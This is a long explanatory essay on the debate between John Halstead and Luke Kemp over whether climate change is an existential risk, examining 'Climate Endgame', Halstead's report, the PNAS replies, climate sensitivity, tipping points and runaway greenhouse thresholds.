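# John Halstead and Luke Kemp on whether climate change is an existential risk

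## Before August 2022: the question and the two camps

Two works on the worst that climate change could do to humanity appeared in August 2022. In "Climate Endgame", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Luke Kemp and ten co-authors argued that a climate catastrophe was plausible and that researchers had neglected it. They called for a research programme and did not estimate how likely the catastrophe was. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, John Halstead (2022) estimated the risk of a narrower class of outcomes, putting the chance that climate change would end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects at around 1 in 100,000.

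Halstead came to the subject from philanthropy. He had worked at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving away part of their wealth, and helped set up its climate fund. From 2021 he studied climate change as a researcher for the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill co-founded effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good.

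Kemp has a doctorate in international relations and long experience of environmental negotiations, and he worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He told Jones and Klemperer in a November 2022 interview that he had joined the effective altruism community in Australia in 2017 and then drifted away (*Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, in the British journal *Renewal*). He came back at the end of 2018, more or less by necessity, because effective altruists were the main funders of research on catastrophic risk.

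Neither Halstead nor Kemp trained as a climate scientist, and both relied on people who had. Kemp's co-authors included the Earth system scientists Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton. Halstead's reviewers included the climate scientists Matthew Huber of Purdue and Dan Lunt of Bristol.

### Who answered whom

The two hardly argued with each other. Kemp appears never to have replied to Halstead by name, in print or on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where Halstead announced his report. Most of the criticism of the report there came from Gideon Futerman, a forum contributor, and someone writing as A.C. Skraeling. Halstead guessed that Skraeling was Carla Zoe Cremer, who had written a critique of the field with Kemp the year before. Cremer denied it under her own name, and Halstead apologised. Halstead also responded to Kemp in that thread by listing errors he saw in "Climate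 Endgame", but Kemp does not seem to have been taking part.

Kemp came closest to replying to Halstead in November 2022, when he criticised MacAskill. MacAskill had written that it was hard to see how even 7 to 10°C of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Émile P. Torres asked Kemp about such claims for *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022). Kemp answered that 10°C would mean lethal heat for billions of people, and that it was "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse because some regions could still grow food. The blog post *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reprints his answer. Halstead had done climate research for MacAskill's book, so the remark bears on his work indirectly.

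The people around them had more contact with each other. Matthew Burgess, an environmental researcher who had reviewed Halstead's report, wrote a critical letter to PNAS with Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie, and Kemp and his co-authors replied. Goodwin Gibbins of Oxford commented on Halstead's draft and co-authored both "Climate Endgame" and one of the later replies to critics, Kemp, Xu and colleagues' *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022).

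### Existential risk, catastrophe and the long term

Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers of the early 2000s shaped the field, applied "existential risk" to outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Cremer and Kemp, *Democratising Risk*, 2021). In plainer terms, it is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Kemp uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean the probability of losing 25 percent of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

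Suppose that harvests fail on several continents for years, and that famine and war kill two billion of the world's eight billion people. The six billion survivors, about as many people as were alive in 1999, keep their libraries, their seed stocks and most of their technology. Two centuries later, their descendants are as numerous and prosperous as people were before. On Kemp's definition, this is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity's long-term potential has survived.

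A low estimate of existential risk therefore doesn't rule out a high catastrophic risk. Someone could accept Halstead's 1 in 100,000 and still believe that climate change has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a quarter of humanity. Kemp (2023) later said in his chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that "Is climate change an existential threat?" was not a sensible question, and that the existing definitions of "existential" were no use for assessing catastrophic risk.

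Many effective altruists still see an enormous difference between the two kinds of disaster because of longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher Ben Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, remarks that this sounds almost like a platitude, but he thinks it is radical because of how far ahead longtermists look. Halstead considers thousands of years and beyond, and he rejects what economists call pure time preference, which means counting a person's welfare for less merely because it lies in the future. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would count as much as about 145 deaths five centuries from now.

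Without that discount, the number of people who might still live dominates the calculation. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives if humanity never leaves Earth. If each of those lives counts equally, a 1 in 5 million chance of extinction means an expected loss of two billion lives, the same as the certain death of a quarter of humanity in the example above. This arithmetic also makes climate change hard to dismiss. If an existential catastrophe meant the loss of all those lives, a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean an expected loss of a hundred billion. Longtermists who give climate change a low priority must also assume that other dangers are larger or that money and work achieve more against them.

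### How hot, and how effective altruists rank problems

How hot the world could get depends partly on emissions. Climate researchers feed their models with standard pathways of future greenhouse gas concentrations, including the very high RCP8.5 and the medium-low RCP4.5. The numbers give the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. SSP5-8.5 is the later version of RCP8.5. Warming also depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. If the sensitivity is 3°C, going from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 560 eventually warms the world by 3°C, and a second doubling, to 1,120, adds roughly another 3°C. There are also tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet is a standard example.

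None of this settles whether someone with money or a career to give should spend it on the climate. For that, effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. The terms can sound like a loose checklist, but they have a fairly exact meaning when set out as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

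The first factor is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The percentages cancel, leaving the good that the next dollar would do. Neglectedness can greatly affect the result. By Halstead's estimate, society spends roughly $1 trillion a year on climate change. Another $10 million would increase that budget by about 0.001 percent, but it would increase a $100 million budget for another problem by 10 percent. If the two problems were equally tractable, climate change would have to be about ten thousand times larger in scale for the extra money to do as much good there.

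The answer applies only to the next unit of money or work, given what others already spend. A government can't use it to divide its whole budget. Kemp's objection to the method is political. He told Jones and Klemperer that the emphasis on tractability leads people to choose cheap, feasible projects and avoid challenging power. He may be right about the movement's habits, but that has no bearing on how likely climate change is to end civilisation. It is harder to defend the way the formula scores each problem separately, since one problem may make another worse.

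### Before the two reports

Effective altruists had been uneasy about climate change for years. In *Doing Good Better* (2015), MacAskill reported economists' estimates that it would cost around 2 percent of world output, but criticised them for considering only the most likely amount of warming. He thought a rise of 10°C or more was very unlikely but might cause civilisation to collapse. In his later book, he was much less alarmed about warming on that scale.

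Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the movement, was moving in the opposite direction. At a conference in 2018, he said that effective altruists probably did neglect climate change, and that he worried about it more than he had before looking into it. He was struck by the uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Scientists then estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a two in three chance that the true value was in that range, and Ord took this to leave a one in six chance that it was higher. He also spoke of "existential risk factors", conditions such as a war between great powers that might not destroy humanity themselves but would make it more likely that something else did.

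In 2019 members of the EA Forum debated whether the movement had neglected climate change. Borrowing Ord's idea, the critics argued that a world struggling with four degrees of warming would find it harder to agree on disarmament or control dangerous biotechnology. They also said that the ranking method treated the world as static and ignored urgency, and that a movement which seemed indifferent to climate change would put off potential recruits. They did not claim that climate change would itself destroy humanity, and on that point they agreed with Halstead, who was already writing on the subject. Ozymandias, a pseudonymous contributor, had also argued on the forum that many people would die and many more would go hungry, but that humanity would survive. The disagreement was already about indirect harm. Halstead granted that warming might raise the risk of nuclear war but found it hard to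 say how.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each of the main dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. He put climate change at 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and artificial intelligence that does not share human values at 1 in 10. These were judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overstated the risk from AI threefold and understated the risk from climate change threefold, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as high. The ranking would not hold if he had made a deeper mistake about how such risks arise. Halstead later called Ord's climate figure too high. He shared Ord's view of where the main risks lay, but said that he largely took it for granted, and his own research was about climate change.

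In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp criticized the field's foundations, in particular what they called the techno-utopian approach. They described it as a combination of strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so every additional happy person is a gain. Transhumanism sees value in moving beyond the present human form. Bostrom had also counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress would then count as one, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Few people would accept that, and the two argued that a field that hoped to advise governments should not build such a view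 into its basic term.

They also cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. They conceded that an unpopular view can still be true. This part of their case also has little bearing on climate change in particular, because human extinction is a disaster on nearly every moral view, and Halstead maintains that his ranking would hold for someone who cared only about people now alive.

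The complaint about method matters more for the climate. Specialists in risk assessment commonly separate a hazard, such as a drought, from exposure (who and what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them). A drought does far more harm in a country without food reserves than in one with full granaries. Cremer and Kemp argued that the dominant approach ignored such work. By their count, other scholars had cited Bostrom's two founding papers 1,046 times by May 2021, but had cited one of the few papers to propose a framework of hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures only 24 times. An assessor who asks of each hazard whether it could kill everyone will tend to give climate change a low score, since much of the harm that worries Kemp would come through other failures that warming triggers.

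Kemp later told Jones and Klemperer that this habit of considering hazards one at a time was one reason longtermists neglected climate change. He also blamed a lack of scientific expertise and a faith that superintelligent machines would arrive first and solve the problem. In the same answer he said that climate change would take "centuries, if not millennia" to become an extinction-level risk, so he and Halstead held similar views on near-term extinction.

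When Skraeling asked Halstead why he had not discussed *Democratising Risk*, Halstead replied that it was "not very good", had not gone through peer review, and was not mainly about climate change. The point about peer review carries little weight coming from him, since he had chosen his own reviewers and decided himself when to publish. He was right that the paper was not mainly about climate change, and Skraeling granted this. Cremer and Kemp had criticised how the field assessed risk in general, and nobody had yet shown that a better method would rank climate change higher.

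## August to November 2022: "Climate Endgame" and the replies in PNAS

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers should study the worst that climate change could plausibly do, especially because nobody could reliably estimate its probability. They expected between 2.1 and 3.9°C of warming by 2100 on the trajectory of early 2022, and about 2.1°C if governments kept every long-term pledge. Very high warming is unlikely, but the distribution of possible outcomes has a fat tail, which makes such warming much more likely than it would be under a bell curve. Thawing permafrost and a drying Amazon could also release carbon and keep atmospheric concentrations rising after human emissions had begun to fall.

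A fat tail matters more if damage grows faster than temperature, which the authors thought likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90 percent chance of 3°C of warming, which would cost 5 percent of world output, and a 10 percent chance of 6°C, which would cost 60 percent. The 3°C outcome then contributes 4.5 percentage points to the expected loss and the 6°C outcome contributes 6, for a total of 10.5 percent. An analyst who considered only the most likely outcome would put the loss at 5 percent.

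That calculation needs probabilities, and "Climate Endgame" doubted that anyone had them. It classed climate damage as a case of "deep uncertainty", where people don't know the odds of different outcomes, what would cause them or even the range of what could happen. One rule for such cases is minimax, which ranks policies by their worst outcome. If the worst outcome is a loss of 50 under a cheap policy and a loss of 10 under an expensive one, minimax favours the expensive one, however small the chance of losing 50. Applying the rule requires knowing what the worst outcomes are, which is why the paper called for research. It still quoted odds for high climate sensitivity and hoped that further work would yield "rough probabilistic guides".

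"Climate Endgame" also suggested practical uses for research on worst-case climate change. In the 1980s, the idea of nuclear winter had helped rally support for disarmament. A government considering spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would need to compare the dangers, including abrupt warming if the spraying stopped, with the worst that might happen without it. Countries could also sign a "tail risk treaty", with stronger commitments that would take effect when early-warning indicators pointed to abrupt change.

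"Climate Endgame" gave four reasons to think a global catastrophe possible. Changes in climate had played a role in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies and in past mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could also strain food, water and economies together until failures spread from country to country, as they did in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The paper called this systemic risk. Finally, warming could create latent risk, which does no harm until something else goes wrong. For example, a country that could cope with poor harvests in peacetime might starve on the same harvests after a nuclear war. The historical argument is the hardest to apply to the present, because modern trade can make up for a local crop failure, though it can also spread a shock. The paper itself advised care with premodern cases.

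### How much the wording commits the authors to

Kemp and his co-authors gave no probability of extinction or collapse. They also set aside the term "existential risk" as "deeply ambiguous", because anyone who uses it must first specify humanity's long-term values. They defined narrower terms instead. An "extinction threat" is "a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk", and a "global catastrophic threat" is the equivalent for the risk of losing a quarter of humanity. They admitted that "plausible" and "significant contributor" were ambiguous and that the population thresholds were partly arbitrary.

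These definitions commit "Climate Endgame" to very little. On Ord's estimates, climate change adds about a hundredth as much existential risk as artificial intelligence does, and it is unclear whether a hundredth counts as "significant". If Halstead's 1 in 100,000 replaces Ord's figure for the climate, the fraction falls to a ten-thousandth, which few people would call significant. "Climate Endgame" asks whether climate change could be an extinction threat but never quite asserts that it is one. It does conclude that there is "ample evidence that climate change could become catastrophic", which on its own definitions means that climate change could plausibly add a significant amount to the chance of losing a quarter of humanity. Halstead could accept that without changing his estimate.

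Their conclusion includes a bolder claim, that the world could enter such "endgames" at "even modest levels of warming". Their glossary defines "endgame territory" as the conditions in which climate change counts as an extinction threat. If they meant "endgames" in that sense, they were making a claim about extinction that nothing else in the paper establishes. A looser reading of the word fits better with *Reply to Kelman*, in which Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered the disaster researcher Ilan Kelman. They called the paper a perspectives piece that offered a rationale and an approach for others to build on.

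### Extreme heat and failing maize

"Climate Endgame" projected that by about 2070, around 2 billion people would live in places with an annual average temperature above 29°C. Now 30 million people do, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The projection assumes a fairly high emissions pathway, SSP3-7.0, and the population growth that goes with it. The 2 billion are people exposed to the heat, not deaths, and an annual average of 29°C does not by itself make a place uninhabitable.

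SSP3-7.0, which critics called implausible, gives 2.8°C of warming by about 2070. Halstead himself expected around 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, so lower emissions would delay much of this heat by some thirty years without preventing it. The objection to the pathway is therefore weaker here than it might seem. However, the heat may affect fewer people than projected, since populations may grow more slowly than the projection assumes.

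The authors then compared the map of future heat with an index of fragile states, and marked the capitals of nuclear-armed countries and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. They found a "striking overlap" between heat and fragility, but the index describes fragility in 2021, and they called it a rough proxy. The overlap is a good reason to look for ways heat could bring down a government, but it is not evidence that heat would do so.

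For food, they relied on *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, in which Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018) combined data on maize harvests with temperature projections. Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that four leading maize countries would all lose more than 10 percent of their production in the same year. That chance is virtually zero today, but rises to 7 percent a year at 2°C of warming and 86 percent at 4°C. Tigchelaar and colleagues assumed no progress in breeding heat-tolerant maize, which probably makes their estimates too high, and no increase in how much temperatures vary from year to year, which may make them too low.

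Kemp and his co-authors misdescribed this result as covering the top four maize-producing regions, with 87 percent of world production. Tigchelaar and colleagues had studied the top four exporters, with 87 percent of world exports. The difference is large because much of the world's maize is never exported. Four bad harvests at once would hit importing countries hard, but much less than 87 percent of the world's crop would be affected.

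Newer research points to a danger at lower levels of warming. Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026), in *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, estimated the chance that simultaneous droughts would strike a record-shattering share of the world's maize land at least once between 2026 and 2099 at 52 percent under intermediate emissions and 60 percent under high emissions, though their models disagreed widely. They measured soil moisture, so the size of the lost harvest is unknown. Because the two estimates are close, a world that avoids the highest emissions would still face most of this risk.

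### Has research neglected dangerous warming?

Kemp and his co-authors based much of their complaint about neglect on two studies that Florian Jehn led and Kemp co-wrote. Jehn's team searched the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and counted how often each temperature appeared. Their 2021 study compared these counts with how likely each amount of warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million. Warming of 3°C or more had roughly a two in three chance but made up just over 10 percent of mentions. In 2022 they found that only 14 percent of the temperatures mentioned in the IPCC's sixth assessment were above 2°C.

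This is a crude measure. Governments had adopted targets of 1.5 and 2°C in Paris in 2015 and asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, so those numbers were bound to appear often. Many of the higher temperatures in the count did not refer to global warming. One volume mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the temperature that suits salmon. Jehn's team pointed out that these false matches made high warming look better covered than it was.

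Halstead raised a different objection when Jehn posted the studies on the EA Forum. He said that researchers who study climate impacts usually report results for RCP8.5, which means more than 4°C of warming by 2100, and that a search for temperatures can miss this. He returned to the point in the thread about *Climate Change & Longtermism*, where he wrote that almost every chart in the IPCC's report on impacts included 4.4°C. Jehn had described warming of 3°C and above as "severely neglected", and Halstead said this was simply untrue.

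In October 2022 PNAS published a similar objection. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that RCP8.5 and its successor made up about half of those in the IPCC's two latest reports on impacts. They regarded these scenarios as implausible, and feared that more work on them would crowd out research on more likely futures. They preferred a medium pathway with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming, for which they cited damage of about 2 to 15 percent of world output in 2100, with most countries still much richer than today. They agreed that researchers should explore unlikely global catastrophes, but warned that exaggerated fears had done harm before. For example, false predictions of overpopulation had contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy.

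Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, rightly answered that counting high-emission scenarios does not measure how much researchers study catastrophe. A hydrologist can model floods under RCP8.5, and an agronomist can model wheat, without either studying what happens when floods, crop failures and export bans occur together. This also weakens Jehn's evidence, because a report could mention 5°C often and still treat each kind of damage separately.

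"Climate Endgame" had better evidence in a review of research on climate and health. Of 2,143 papers published between 1985 and 2013, only 189, or 9 percent, had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Halstead's report supports the paper here. He found that research on warming above 4.4°C was sparse and that indirect risks were "under-researched", and he could find essentially no literature on many of the links between climate change and war. Researchers have studied the separate effects of 3 or 4°C of warming in detail, but they have done much less work on hotter worlds, the centuries after 2100 and how disasters combine.

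In the same reply, Kemp and colleagues accused their critics of confusing catastrophe with high warming. A moderately warm world could also suffer a catastrophe, they argued, because the risk depends on five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, and the layers were independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the chain would still be about 5 percent:

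1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.049

The distinction is sound, but the arithmetic does not support it. The 99 percent is an assumption, and at 99.9 percent the chance of catastrophe drops to 0.5 percent. The formula also requires only one bad layer for a catastrophe, yet high emissions harm nobody unless the climate responds to them. If all five layers had to go wrong, independent chances of 1 percent each would give a 1 in 10 billion chance of catastrophe. But the layers affect one another, so neither calculation gives a usable estimate.

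The other letters to PNAS came from people who agreed that extreme climate risks deserved more study. Kelman thought the paper's use of planetary boundaries and tipping points was "uncritical", and Kemp and colleagues replied that a solid literature supported both ideas. Bhowmik and two co-authors feared that talk of catastrophe would make it seem inevitable and paralyse people. Kemp and colleagues found no strong evidence for this. Reviews comparing fearful with hopeful messages had mixed results, and in one study worry predicted support for climate action better than hope did. J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig doubted that the IPCC was the right body to assess such risks, and suggested an independent government agency like the US Geological Survey. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) conceded that the IPCC was slow and tended towards the lowest common denominator, but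 thought few other bodies had its legitimacy.

"Climate Endgame" called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. In January 2024 the panel instead settled on a single special report for its current cycle, about cities. The outline it approved in 2025 for its next main assessment does include a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely events with a high impact. The chapter is in the volume on physical science, so it covers the hazards more directly than the wars or famines that might follow.

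When Jehn returned to the question in November 2025, he considered RCP8.5 practically impossible and did not want researchers to go back to it. He still thought too much work had gone into warming below 2°C, which the world was likely to exceed, and he cited a 2024 review that found no suitable scenario matching the policies governments had promised. He mainly asked for research on how crop failures, tipping points and collapsing ecosystems might interact above 3°C. This complaint is narrower than the one in 2021, and Halstead's point about the charts does not address it.

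### The two errors that Halstead alleged

Halstead used "Climate Endgame" to show that peer review lets mistakes through. One of his examples was the paper's claim that there was an 18 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, for which it cited the IPCC's entire report on physical science. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C (at least a 66 percent chance of containing the true value) and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C (at least a 90 percent chance).

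If the remaining probability splits evenly between the two ends, as Halstead assumed, about 17 percent lies above 4°C and 5 percent above 5°C. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C must be between these figures, perhaps around 10 percent, so it cannot be 18 percent.

Halstead acknowledged that the IPCC does not say whether the probability outside its range is split evenly between high and low values. An uneven split could allow an 18 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, but it would have to be quite lopsided. No more than 10 percent can lie above 5°C, so at least 8 percent would have to lie between 4.5 and 5°C. Values closer to the best estimate should be more likely, so at least another 8 percent would lie between 4 and 4.5°C. The total above 4°C would then be at least 26 percent, leaving at most 8 percent below 2.5°C. Halstead was right that the 18 percent does not follow from the ranges. It is close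 to the one in six that Ord had derived from the older, wider range, so "Climate Endgame" may have used an outdated number.

His other example was their statement that higher economic growth "could make RCP8.5 35% more likely". The study they cited had found a probability greater than 35 percent that concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. If RCP8.5 had a 4 percent chance, making it 35 percent more likely would raise that to only 5.4 percent, so the authors had understated their source. The study's estimate has not held up well, though. In later projections by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, the successor to RCP8.5 lies above the 99th percentile.

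Neither mistake undermines the case for research. A one in ten chance that the climate is 50 percent more sensitive than the best estimate is enough to justify studying the consequences, and "Climate Endgame" had already said that falling renewable energy prices might steer the world away from RCP8.5. The sensitivity figure would matter more in an estimate of the total risk, because going from 18 to 10 percent cuts the probability of the highest sensitivities by almost half.

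Climate sensitivity could also still be high. The IPCC narrowed its range by combining several lines of evidence, but climate models on their own have not converged. "Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity", a 2024 paper, notes that the latest generation of models gives a wider range than the previous one, with a higher upper end. In 2025 Shoshiro Minobe and colleagues reported that 2023 and 2024 had been warmer than expected even after they allowed for El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. Jehn read this as a sign that sensitivity might be higher, or feedbacks stronger, than the standard estimates. Sensitivity describes warming over centuries, so two hot years are weak evidence about it, and Jehn said that it would take more data to be sure.

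## August 2022: Halstead's report and how it reaches 1 in 100,000

In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, which runs to more than 430 pages, Halstead estimated how much carbon people will emit, how much that will warm the world and what effects the warming will have. He separated direct risk, such as deaths from heat or crop failure, from indirect risk, where people harm one another and climate change is an underlying cause. He struggled to get the direct risk of extinction over all future time above 1 in 100,000. That was also his best guess for the indirect risk, which he calculated from the chance of war. Most of his detailed estimates of the direct risk were far lower, so the headline figure depends mainly on the war calculation.

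Halstead's report was not a reply to "Climate Endgame", which had come out about two weeks earlier. He said the timing had left him no time to discuss the paper.

### From emissions to warming

Halstead thought RCP4.5 was the most likely pathway under the policies of 2022, and put the chance of SSP5-8.5 closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. Much of his case rests on the falling price of clean energy. Solar power's cost fell by 15 percent a year in the 2010s, but none of 2,905 model projections for that decade showed it falling by more than 6 percent a year. SSP5-8.5 also requires average world income to reach $140,000 a year while each person burns far more coal than now, which is an odd combination because people that rich would probably pay for cleaner energy.

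The IPCC's central estimate for RCP4.5 is 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century. Halstead put the chance of 4°C at around 5 percent and of 6°C at well below 1 percent. The 5 percent is close to a 2021 result from Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery, who projected each country's population, income per person and emissions per dollar, and multiplied the three together. Their 90 percent range was 2.1 to 3.9°C.

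Later work has supported his central forecast. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges. The researchers designing scenarios for the next IPCC assessment have dropped SSP5-8.5 because they consider its emissions implausible.

Halstead also expected climate policy to strengthen, but this forecast has fared worse. He cited the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidised clean energy, but Congress cut back many of its subsidies in 2025. He also noted that the International Energy Agency had stopped publishing a scenario based on current policies, because the world was changing too fast for it to be useful. The agency brought the scenario back in November 2025, and in it warming reaches about 2.9°C by 2100.

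Halstead's worst case was that people would burn all the fossil fuel they could ever recover. He put this at 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, slightly above the highest estimate he found. Some climate scientists had assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes remained, but much of that lies in narrow coal seams more than a kilometre down, where miners could extract only a fraction. Burning 3 trillion tonnes would most likely warm the world by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

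Halstead put the chance of this ever happening at 1 in 500,000, since it would take a breakthrough in coal extraction while cleaner technologies stalled for centuries. The estimate is a judgement, and one of its inputs is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would burn all the fuel if technology stagnated. A reviewer thought 1 in 100 more plausible, which would make the final figure ten times higher.

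### Could warming kill everyone directly?

Halstead thought warming could most plausibly kill everyone through a feedback that ran out of control. In a runaway greenhouse, water vapour traps so much heat that all the surface water evaporates and the ground reaches about 1,300°C. A moist greenhouse begins at an average surface temperature of about 67°C, compared with 15°C today, and the planet then loses its water to space over hundreds of millions of years. People would die long before the water was gone, because crops would fail almost everywhere.

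Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise carbon dioxide to about 1,600 parts per million (ppm). Halstead found that a runaway greenhouse would need at least 3,000 ppm. One model put the threshold at 3,300 ppm, on what its authors called "the most alarmist assumptions possible", and others put it at 10,000 or more. But in a 2016 paper, Max Popp and colleagues found a transition to a moist greenhouse at only 1,500 ppm. They had modelled a planet covered by an ocean 50 metres deep. Halstead put the equivalent for the real Earth at about 4,400 ppm, and Popp told him that the work was more relevant to planets around other stars. Halstead later accepted that his passage on the moist greenhouse needed revision.

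His summary calls a runaway from fossil fuels "impossible", but the chapter itself is more careful. It quotes a 2012 review by Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson, who warned that scientists had a weak understanding of hot, steamy atmospheres. One researcher told Halstead that burning all the fuel would carry a 10 percent chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse. He thought this too high but used it in one of his three estimates of the direct risk:

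| Route to extinction | Chance of the emissions | Chance of the fatal step | Direct risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| Sudden loss of cloud | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

Some of these assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Halstead doubted that 10°C of warming would cause extinction, because cooler regions would remain habitable and only warming of more than 20°C would destroy farming in the main food-producing regions. But the emissions figures all come from his model of stalled technology. If the reviewer's tenfold correction also applied to the cloud estimate, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, five times the 1 in 100,000 that Halstead struggled to exceed.

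He also suggested that unknown errors in the models might cancel out, since without carbon emissions the world might enter another ice age. This is hard to accept, because a moist greenhouse would kill everyone, whereas people survived the last ice age.

Halstead's other main evidence comes from the distant past. He says that during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a burst of warming about 56 million years ago, temperatures were 17°C above pre-industrial levels and carbon dioxide was above 2,000 ppm. No runaway warming followed. The sun has brightened since then, but only enough to add about 0.6°C.

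Kemp and his co-authors had seen more cause for worry in earlier climates, which they linked to mass extinctions. Halstead had already acknowledged in his report that climate change accompanied ecological disasters before the Cretaceous period, which began 145 million years ago, but he had found no such pattern afterwards. He discussed the theory that ecology and geography made life more vulnerable when the continents formed a single mass, Pangaea.

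Life's survival through past hot periods is better evidence against a runaway greenhouse than against Kemp's wider concern. People now add carbon to the air perhaps ten times as fast as it entered during the Paleocene-Eocene event, and no earlier species depended on a worldwide trade in grain. A selection effect also makes this survival somewhat weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be here to study a hot period that had sterilised the Earth.

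### Clouds, ocean currents and ice

Halstead worried most about three tipping points. The most extreme is the loss of the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated these clouds and found that they broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 ppm. This added 8°C to the roughly 5°C of warming by that point. Halstead thought hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, and the survivors would be stuck in an extremely hot world for millennia. Scientists disagree about whether the effect is real, so he put the chance that it is at 50%.

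At the growth rate he cites, 2.5 ppm a year, carbon dioxide would take more than three centuries to reach 1,200 ppm. Low clouds are already changing, however. Helge Goessling and colleagues reported in December 2024 that the Earth had reflected a record-low share of sunlight in 2023, largely because there was less low cloud. The decline was gradual and occurred with carbon dioxide at about a third of Schneider's threshold, so it is better evidence about climate sensitivity than about a sudden break-up.

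The evidence has shifted more on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Its collapse would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa. Halstead reported a 1 to 5 percent chance of collapse at 4°C, and said models probably understated it. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that the circulation weakened but kept going in 34 climate models under extreme conditions, because winds over the Southern Ocean continued to drive it.

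Later that year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued past 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 percent of the runs with high emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions. Few models run that far, so these shares are not probabilities, but they suggest that Halstead's range was too low, at least for the centuries after 2100.

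He also feared that the West Antarctic Ice Sheet might collapse at more than 3°C of warming and raise the seas by about 5 metres in a century. Newer research suggests a lower threshold but a slower rise. Chris Stokes and colleagues argued in 2025 that even present warming, if it lasted, would probably cause several metres of sea-level rise over coming centuries. Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues found in 2024 that one of the fastest proposed mechanisms, in which tall ice cliffs collapse one after another, was unlikely to destroy the Thwaites Glacier this century.

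Neither a failed ocean current nor a lost ice sheet would plausibly kill everyone. They could matter more for the indirect risk, particularly if a weaker monsoon led to hunger in India.

### Economic damage

Halstead preferred "bottom-up" economic models, which estimate the damage to farming, health, coasts and other sectors separately and then add it up. In these models, 4°C of warming reduces world output by about 5 percent compared with a future without climate change. If average income would otherwise quadruple by 2100, a 5 percent loss would leave it at 3.8 times today's level. Halstead acknowledged that these models omit tipping points, war and possible effects on long-run growth.

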